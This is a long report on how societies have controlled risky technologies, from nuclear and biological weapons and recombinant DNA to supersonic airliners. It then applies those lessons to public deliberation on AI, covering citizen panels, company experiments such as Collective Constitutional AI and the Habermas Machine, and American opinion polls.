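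The split ended the formal conflict, but the new regulator inherited the old one's staff and habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old outlook of promoting nuclear power had survived. The effect of the split is also hard to judge because orders for new reactors collapsed in the same decade, partly due to their cost. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission is therefore better evidence that a conflict of interest can last a long time than that a reorganisation cures it.

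### How far nuclear weapons spread

Although the Baruch Plan failed, nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people feared. On 21 March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

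Kennedy's figures were more a warning than a forecast. The version in Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* includes the condition "unless we are successful", and he had a reason to choose alarming numbers because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. The gap between the fifteen or twenty nuclear powers he warned of and today's nine therefore does not measure what any policy achieved.

The main policy was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian plants. In return, they could get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. The agency, founded in 1957, does not own the plants, and Summerscales calls it a weaker version of the authority Baruch had proposed.

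Barnard and colleagues would presumably have expected such an agency to fail, and it has had serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the agency's inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, which never joined the treaty, made its 1974 device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. Yet dozens of countries that could probably build a bomb have not done so, and most of them accept inspection.

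States accept nuclear inspections partly because nuclear plants are few and fairly separate from the rest of the economy, so an inspector learns little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Other factors helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty limit the spread of nuclear weapons. American protection gave allies such as Japan less need for their own bomb, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Sweden gave up its plans after a long public debate. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them as apartheid was ending. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted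 to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the number of nuclear powers much more than the number of weapons. The arms race between the superpowers produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons. Hatz notes that critics have accused the nuclear regime of dividing countries into ranks, and that plans for a club of advanced AI countries carry the same risk.

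### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Nuclear inspection has been imperfect, but there was no inspection for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons. Each government decides for itself whether it is complying. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

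President Nixon ended the United States' offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The Soviet Union signed the convention but expanded its own programme. In April 1974, a year before the convention came into force, it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. This became the largest known biological weapons programme in history, and its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

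On 2 April 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 68 people died. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the secret police took away the hospital records, but two pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. American officials suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, looked into the outbreak and found the Soviet explanation plausible.

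The secret came out only when people could leave or speak freely. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and said the programme was ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team of researchers to the city, and they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant that day.

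Before the Sverdlovsk accident, a 1971 biological weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea appears to have accidentally started a smallpox outbreak that infected ten people and killed three. The public did not learn of the outbreak until 2002.

Soviet rulers had the power to direct this technology and could have stopped it at any time, but nobody outside a small circle could detect a problem or challenge a decision. People in Sverdlovsk could not ask what the plant was making, and newspapers could not report it. This supports Dahl's argument that rulers whom nobody can remove or criticise are dangerous guardians. In this case, though, the leaders knew about the programme and wanted it, and secrecy kept everyone else from objecting as well as keeping bad news from the leaders.

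Democracies have hidden biological weapons work too. In 1950 the U.S. Navy sprayed bacteria that it thought harmless over San Francisco to see how a germ attack would spread, and residents did not find out until 1976. But newspapers then reported the story, and the Senate held hearings while the officials' successors were in office. The two countries did differ, but two governments are limited evidence, and Nixon ended the American programme partly because his advisers thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

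The convention failed to stop the Soviet programme, which looks like a simple argument for inspectors. Neither side could check on the other, and this may have made matters worse. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director before he emigrated, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

Inspection would have been much harder than in the nuclear case. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and such tanks are common in industry. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had sweeping rights to search Iraq, but they still needed four years to get it to admit that it had made biological weapons. Much of their evidence was that Iraq could not account for tonnes of imported nutrients for growing bacteria. Governments spent the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected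 the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

Inspectors might have made cheating harder without reliably preventing it. The convention probably still did some good. It gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for confronting Mikhail Gorbachev after Pasechnik's defection, and few governments now defend biological weapons openly. But the norm did not restrain the Soviet government, which could break it in secret.

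### Recombinant DNA: the scientists' pause

Biologists were debating the safety of genetic engineering while the Soviet Union was preparing to use it in weapons. Recombinant DNA researchers join genetic material from different organisms, often by inserting a gene into a bacterium, which copies it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents with DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

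In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to prepare guidelines. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions graded by risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, and nobody should do the riskiest ones yet.

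The NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory security from P1 to P4. The guidelines applied only to federally funded research, so private companies did not have to follow them.

The pause in recombinant DNA research worked for reasons that may be hard to repeat. The field was small, most of its members depended on a few public funders, and hardly anyone yet had a product to sell. The pause was also short and covered only some experiments. Lawyers at Asilomar reminded the researchers that they might be liable for any harm they caused, which apparently made them take the risks more seriously.

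The scientists also set the terms of the pause. The people who wanted to do the experiments decided how much risk their neighbours should bear, and the organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, ten months after their government had created Biopreparat, its biological weapons organisation.

### Cambridge appoints a citizens' board

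Local residents had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in a building with a persistent ant infestation. Some Harvard biologists objected, and a local newspaper covered the story. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarrelling with the university for years, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

The discussion was not calm. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes high-school students singing "This Land Is Your Land", an official dressed as the American flag, and testimony from professors and deans. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by a group of radical scientists. It also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review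 Board.

In 1976, Cambridge City Manager James Sullivan had to decide who should sit on the city's review board for recombinant DNA research. Some residents wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members. Sullivan rejected this because he thought the supporters and opponents would spend their time lobbying the neutral members. Others told him that only scientists could understand the subject. The Harvard Crimson reported that he instead named nine residents, whom he described as laymen, and gave them two months.

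The chairman, Daniel Hayes, was a former mayor who sold heating oil. The other members included a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a community activist and a philosopher of science who taught urban policy. One member was a doctor with experience of infectious diseases, but nobody on the board did recombinant DNA research.

Two months was not enough, so the council extended the moratorium by another three. The board met about twice a week, mostly to question scientists from both sides. It also held a mock trial in which scientists argued for and against the research and the members acted as the jury. Like any lay panel, the members could not judge the biology for themselves, but the trial let them hear one expert answer another and notice which points nobody disputed.

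In January 1977 the board recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra local rules. Laboratories would have to train their staff in safety and include technicians on their safety committees, because technicians would be exposed first. They would also have to test whether their bacteria were the intended weakened strain, and monitor workers' health. A permanent city committee would oversee all this. The board added that scientists should not decide among themselves which risks the public ought to accept.

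Experts on both sides approved of the result. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement", and that Meselson, who supported the research, praised the board in more general terms. The council made the recommendations law in February and banned P4 experiments.

### What became of the research

In December 1977, three former members of the review board advised the new Cambridge Biohazards Committee to carry out a broad review, according to the student reporter Dahl (1977) in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*. The same month, an overflow crowd attended a meeting at the NIH about relaxing the federal guidelines, as Carlson and Goldhaber (1977) reported in *Recombinant DNA*. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages over the next few years, as experiments gave more evidence that the early fears had been exaggerated.

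The restrictions did hinder some research. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who had attended the 1976 hearing, was racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Federal rules then required a P4 laboratory for work with human genes, and Cambridge did not allow one. In 1978 he took his team to Porton Down, Britain's former biological weapons centre, where the experiment failed because of contamination. A group working with the Californian company Genentech won the race using synthetic DNA, which the federal rules did not cover. The local ban could therefore push an experiment abroad without stopping the technology.

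The moratorium did not drive the industry away. In 1981 Cambridge extended its rules to companies, and Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, soon opened a laboratory there. The city later became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres. Predictable local rules may have helped, since companies knew what they had to do to get permission. But Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies under many different sets of rules.

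The review board succeeded by most reasonable standards. After a heated debate and a close vote, it produced a decision that experts on both sides respected. It probably helped that Sullivan kept committed campaigners off the board, that members had months rather than a weekend, and that the council could turn their advice into law. Their question was also manageable, because they had to decide whether the research would endanger people in Cambridge, not whether humanity should alter genes at all.

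Nobody knows whether the extra safety rules prevented any harm. No serious recombinant DNA accident is known to have happened in Cambridge or in places with weaker rules. But the rules were at least easy to loosen when the danger looked smaller, and Collingridge advised this kind of flexibility for decisions made in ignorance.

### A supersonic airliner that Congress would not pay for

In 1971 the U.S. Congress stopped a technology more directly. The government was paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, which Boeing would build. Opponents complained about the expense, the noise at airports and the sonic boom, a thunder-like bang that people hear along the aeroplane's whole path. Some scientists also feared that it would damage the ozone layer. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, a few days after the House of Representatives had done the same,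 and Boeing abandoned the project.

This was an unusually simple form of democratic control. The representatives did not need an inspectorate or a new law, because the project could not continue without their money. Withholding public money would not stop a developer that can raise billions from private investors.

The United States also lost little by refusing, because its rivals did not gain much by continuing. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only fourteen of the aircraft ever entered airline service, and they stopped flying in 2003. The Soviet equivalent carried passengers for less than a year. Concorde's commercial record suggests that Congress may have stopped a subsidy rather than a profitable technology. The federal government later banned civil supersonic flights over land, but in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to lift that ban, so even this refusal may not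 be permanent.

### Profitable technologies that people did not pursue

Technologies that would have benefited their developers are a better test of restraint. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has been collecting cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people, or for ethical reasons. It does not count a company that drops a product because it would lose money.

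Geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, is one of the larger examples. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries and global organisations have passed up benefits worth between one and ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. The estimate is very uncertain, and it may overstate any single government's incentive because most of the benefit would go to the world at large. A government that cooled the planet would also anger neighbours whose rainfall changed as a result.

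*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Many countries turned away from nuclear power because people feared it, but it had also become expensive, partly because of safety rules. This makes it hard to separate ethical restraint from ordinary economics.

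Restraint may have been a mistake in the case of Covid challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers with the virus. The first began in 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Earlier trials might have saved lives by speeding up the vaccines, although the volunteers would have faced a new disease with no reliable treatment.

These cases count against the strong determinist claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but we can learn less from them about how often people hold back. Suppose campaigners tried to stop a hundred technologies and succeeded with ten. A reader who saw only the ten successes could not tell that the odds were one in ten. To estimate the odds, someone would also need to collect the failures, including the dull and little-known ones.

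### Limits of the historical record

Selection bias affects the nuclear and biological cases too. People study atomic energy because the stakes were enormous and governments kept good records. They study Asilomar because it is the best-known case of scientists stopping their own work. Technologies that people quietly abandoned early leave much less evidence, so the famous cases could make control look easier or harder than it usually is.

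There are also very few cases. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear years as, to some extent, a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions and giving less weight to the outcome. The same caution applies to Cambridge, where one changed vote would have defeated the moratorium.

Even a long record without a disaster can be weak evidence of good control. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk had been a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the following 81 years without a nuclear attack would have been 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent. At 3.6 per cent a year, it would still have been about 5 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but it could be the result of either good control or a fair amount of luck. A risk of 1 per cent a year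 would make a nuclear attack more likely than not over the next 81 years.

Finally, the technologies differ in how easily outsiders can detect them and how easily someone can copy them.

| Technology | What outsiders can detect | What a copy requires | What inspectors might learn besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Tests, reactors and most large enrichment plants | Fissile material, which is slow and costly to make | Fairly little |
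| Biological weapons | Very little, since the equipment has ordinary uses | A living culture, which multiplies by itself, and skill | Medical and industrial secrets |
| Supersonic airliners | Nearly everything | A large factory and billions of dollars | Aircraft designs |
| Training a frontier AI system | Large data centres, but not easily what they are computing | Many advanced chips, a lot of electricity and expert staff | The secrets of the developer and perhaps of its customers |
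| Running an AI model with published weights | Almost nothing | A download and suitable hardware | What private individuals are doing on their computers |

Training a frontier system is thus closer to enriching uranium, while published weights are closer to a germ culture. The comparison with germs is imperfect, because a culture can die or weaken, whereas a file copies exactly. AI also has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology, so governments have more to fear from letting foreign inspectors in. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, while states controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. They also point out that the negotiators of 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima. People trying to control a new technology today may have to act before a comparable event has persuaded their opponents.

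Hatz replies to this kind of objection that a poor match can still be useful, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, several of the proposals Hatz reviews would control advanced chips, a scarce ingredient, the way the consultants of 1946 wanted to control uranium. Chips are in some respects easier to control than ore, because they come from a handful of very complex factories. But prospectors found more uranium within a decade, and developers may likewise learn to train dangerous systems with fewer or older chips. A chip agreement would need a way to detect this.

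## Experiments: citizens deliberating on technology

Citizen panels, like the Cambridge review board, are easier to study than the negotiations of 1946 because organisers have convened hundreds of panels since the 1980s, whereas nobody can rerun the negotiations with a different proposal. Many organisers measured opinions before and after, and a few also had a control group.

### How a deliberative panel works

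Organisers usually want to find out what the public would think if it had time to study a question. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* explains why they combine random sampling with discussion. A good opinion poll reaches a representative sample, but most respondents have hardly thought about the subject. People who attend a public meeting care about the subject but tend to be unrepresentative of the public.

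Organisers therefore begin by drawing names at random. For a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the national statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that 734 people answered the invitation, 177 of them were willing and able to come for four days, and 40 took part. The 177 volunteers were more likely than the 734 respondents to be university graduates and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers partly corrected for this with a weighted draw that favoured groups that had volunteered less. But weighting cannot correct for traits nobody recorded, such as an unusual interest in AI.

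The members then read or watch a briefing that gives the arguments on each side. Outside advisers have usually checked it for balance. The members discuss the briefing in small groups, with a moderator who encourages quieter people to speak, and agree on questions for the experts. Experts who disagree with one another answer in front of the whole panel, and the groups then discuss what they heard.

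A citizens' assembly or jury normally ends with a written report. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, ends with a private questionnaire that the members also completed at the start. A report can contain ideas the organisers never thought of, while the questionnaire measures changes of opinion more exactly and lets members disagree with the group without saying so aloud.

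Fishkin also described a "trilemma", the difficulty of combining equality, mass participation and careful thought. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) takes it as a starting point. An election gives everybody an equal vote but does not make anyone study the issues. Online forums let huge numbers of people argue, but organised groups can dominate them. A panel of forty can be equal and thoughtful, but it leaves out nearly the whole country.

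### Danish citizens and American experts

Denmark made citizens' panels a regular part of technology policy. Its parliament set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 the board held its first consensus conference, on genetic engineering in industry and farming. Each panel had about fifteen members. In the early years the board chose them from volunteers who had answered newspaper advertisements, aiming for a mixture of ages and occupations. The members prepared over two weekends, wrote their own questions and had a say in which experts to invite. After questioning the experts in public, the panel wrote a report that all its members could accept. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but could not change its conclusions.

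The Danish parliament did not have to follow this advice, but sometimes it did. After the 1987 conference, it excluded the genetic engineering of animals from funding under a national biotechnology programme. The panel's influence is hard to judge because some politicians were probably already wary of such research.

The US Congress relied on experts instead. Its Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it. Its staff typically spent more than a year consulting specialists and interest groups, and set out options without recommending one. In 1983 the office found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them.

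An office of experts was well suited to judging whether a lie detector works, since that is mainly a factual question. The Danish panels could tell legislators what ordinary people who had heard the evidence thought about largely moral questions, such as whether a country should pay for the genetic engineering of animals. A legislature could sensibly use both kinds of advice.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Republicans had just won both houses and wanted to cut spending, including Congress's own. Critics also said that the office's reports came too late to be useful, and some conservatives resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence programme. The Danish Board of Technology lost its state grant in budget cuts in 2011 and carried on as a private foundation. Nobody had shown that either body gave bad advice, but each depended on money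 from the legislature it advised, and probably few voters knew enough about either body to object.

### The first trials by AI companies

AI developers took up public deliberation in 2023. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with Constitutional AI. In this method, a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns to prefer those that fit. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to help write such a list.

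The participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that a constitution could not achieve, which left 275. For example, they dropped a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so.

The votes divided the participants into two opinion groups. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95 per cent of the larger group but only 40 per cent of the smaller agrees with a statement. About 77 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. If 86 per cent of each group agrees, the score is 0.74. The researchers kept statements that scored above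 about 0.72, a threshold they chose so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication only partly answers this objection, because a minority too small to form its own group gets little protection.

Huang and her colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. The researchers had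 no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered outsiders ten grants of $100,000 each to design democratic processes. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The teams built prototypes, including video discussion tools and a way for the public to audit AI models. They learned that public opinion can change from one day to the next and that people without good internet access are hard to reach, as VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reported. The programme did not itself give the public a vote on any OpenAI rule.

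Meta's forum was the closest to a standard deliberative poll. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online to discuss how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). They considered 38 proposals, on questions such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations and whether people should be allowed to use one for a romantic relationship. The participants answered two surveys, as did another 1,108 people who did not deliberate.

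### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses AI to mediate between people who disagree. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, and another predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement in the same way.

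Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the drafts propose lowering it, trying the change in local elections first, or leaving it alone. Two people most want to lower it and two most want to leave it alone, but all four rank the trial second. The fifth person ranks the trial first. The trial wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two. Only the order of preference counts, which makes it harder for people to gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

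*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in experiments with 5,734 people preferred statements written by an AI to those written by human mediators. The margin was modest, at 56 per cent of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups mediated by the AI, but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The AI's first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave them somewhat more weight.

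Some critics think the machine is designed for the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system built to find widely acceptable wording may produce something vague, and people might learn more from a clear account of why they disagree.

The Habermas Machine saves mediators time, but participants still have to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would let far more people be represented, but they would not learn anything from a discussion they had not joined.

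### Panels in 2025 and 2026

Later panels have mostly applied similar methods to newer subjects. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were comfortable with agents doing simple tasks and wary of medical or financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the lab's October 2025 panel, in which 254 people discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about work, housing and health care.

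Public bodies and universities have organised panels too. The Belgian Federal Government convened a panel chosen by lot in 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the European Union. An Irish jury of 24 people considered AI in health care in the last months of that year and recommended strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A committee of the Irish parliament has since asked for a full citizens' assembly on AI, first in its first interim report, which SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* summarises, and again in June 2026, when Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still urging the government to act.

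The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term funding for research. The AI research centre that hosted it could benefit from such funding. The members may well have proposed the funding anyway, but a host with nothing to gain would have avoided doubt about its influence. No Swiss authority had asked for the advice, so none had to reply.

### Knowledge, agreement and decisions

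A panel can leave its members better informed without bringing them closer together, and it can do both without affecting any decision.

Learning is hard to separate from persuasion. In Meta's forum, the share of people who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, which looks like learning because the statement is true. But the share who thought AI had a positive impact, which is a matter of judgement, also rose in all four countries, from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States. More participants had also used a chatbot by the end, so some may have changed their minds after trying the product. Comparison with the control group is less informative than it could be, because only 39 per cent of the people invited to deliberate did so, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

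The Anthropic and DeepMind experiments are weaker evidence about informed opinion because neither included a session where participants questioned experts. Anthropic's researchers also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

The evidence on agreement is better. The Habermas Machine reduced disagreement, and the gap between users and non-users of chatbots generally narrowed in Meta's forum. Anthropic's participants mostly agreed before any discussion. On a typical statement, the shares voting for and against differed by about 75 percentage points. But people can easily agree that an AI should be honest and kind. The participants did not have to say what it should do when honesty would be unkind, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts.

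There is much less evidence that the AI trials changed decisions. Anthropic later used one clause from the public's constitution to train a model that it released. OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It says in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it made changes where the two differed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that Meta, Cohere and several governments used results from its international surveys and discussions. These claims come from the organisations themselves, and outsiders can't easily tell what the companies and governments would have done anyway. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what the participants wanted but does not name a product or policy that changed.

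### Input and control

The main objection to the companies' panels is that they give participants input but no control. The company chooses the question, decides when to ask it and interprets the answer. Meta's participants could say how a chatbot should behave, but they could not stop Meta from releasing one. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that such technical solutions take the politics out of political questions. A company could also use a panel to argue that it needs no regulation.

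In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) reply that a company can hand over real power in stages. Their Democracy Levels Framework ranks arrangements by how much of a decision the public process makes. The table applies the levels to the release of a new AI model.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
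| L1 | Informs the decision | The company consults a panel when it likes and interprets the advice |
| L2 | Writes a decision that applies by default | The panel's conditions apply unless the company rejects them under a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must meet the conditions if that is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | Any model above a stated capability triggers a binding panel |
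| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how panels meet |

Ovadya and colleagues place both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at L1. Anthropic's project would have reached L3 if the company had promised beforehand to adopt the result. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, is at L4 for those rulings because Meta has to follow them. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a high level does not by itself make an arrangement democratic. A process can also be binding on something minor, such as a chatbot's tone, while the company still makes every important decision itself.

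Ovadya and colleagues also want organisers to check whether a panel is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate, because binding a company to a badly made decision could be worse than asking for advice. They admit that democratic processes can be slow, but think better methods can speed them up. They argue against leaving the matter to governments because companies know more about their own systems and can act sooner.

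A company can also promise to follow a vote only if turnout reaches a level that it never does. In 2009 Facebook, as Meta was then called, promised to follow its users' votes on certain policies if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2012 it asked users whether to abolish these votes. About 88 per cent of those who voted said no, but fewer than one user in a thousand had voted, so Facebook abolished the votes.

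*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) examines which decisions in developing an AI system people could make collectively. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. People could decide together whether to build a system for a given purpose, what data to train it on, what to train it to do, and whether it is good enough to use.

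They suggest, for example, that the people affected should set binding tests before development begins. Suppose five groups are deciding how far a job-screening program's rejection rates for men and women may differ. They propose limits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 percentage points. The average is 4 and the median, the middle value, is 3. If the last group demands 29 instead of 9 to get its way, the average doubles to 8 but the median is still 3. Using the median therefore gives groups less reason to exaggerate. Bachmann and colleagues know of no established method for choosing the tests and the pass marks together while treating every group fairly.

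Social choice theory also offers ways to check whether public input has any effect. Equal treatment doesn't show that it does, because a system that ignores everyone also treats them equally. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing a system's answer with the one it would have given without public input. If people prefer the answer given without input, the process has made things worse.

This approach suits a single-purpose program better than a frontier system. Bachmann and colleagues assume that each use of a general-purpose system needs separate permission, and such a system may have thousands of uses. They also treat the developer as the final judge of how the system works, so someone else would have to make the developer respect the vote. In Cambridge, the city council did this by turning the review board's advice into law. A legislature could similarly require a developer to meet a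 panel's conditions before a release. It could also give a permanent body access to the test results, so that this body could reconvene the panel if the system later behaved differently.

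## Surveys: whom the public wants in charge of AI

Opinion polls give people less time to study the issue than a citizens' panel does, but they cover whole countries, and pollsters can repeat them every few months. Most recent polls about control of AI come from the United States. Americans' answers about the speed of AI development are much the same from poll to poll, but their answers about who should be in charge depend heavily on the wording.

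### Too fast, too slow or about right

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2 per cent too slowly and 19 per cent at about the right pace, while 16 per cent were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question from 24 to 28 September. Of these, 64 per cent said too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

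Other pollsters got similar results. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked* (2026), about six in ten of 1,005 registered voters polled in January thought the use of AI, as opposed to its development, was moving too quickly. A YouGov poll for The Economist put the figure at 71 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

The less popular answers are more sensitive to the survey's format. Nearly everyone AP-NORC surveyed gave one of three answers, so people without an opinion probably did too, whereas Pew counted 16 per cent as unsure. This may partly explain why four times as many people said "too slowly" to AP-NORC as to Pew.

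The podcast host Rob Wiblin said, without naming a pollster, that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. The 2 per cent matches Pew's survey, but in that survey 67 per cent is the share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so someone has probably mixed up two questions. The mistake barely changes the finding about speed, but it obscures the lack of confidence in government regulation, which is awkward for anyone who wants the government to slow AI down.

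### Safety rules, even if they slow development

Wiblin also said that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. This figure appears to come from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of respondents, including 79 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep its rules on data security and AI safety even if this slowed development. Nine per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure.

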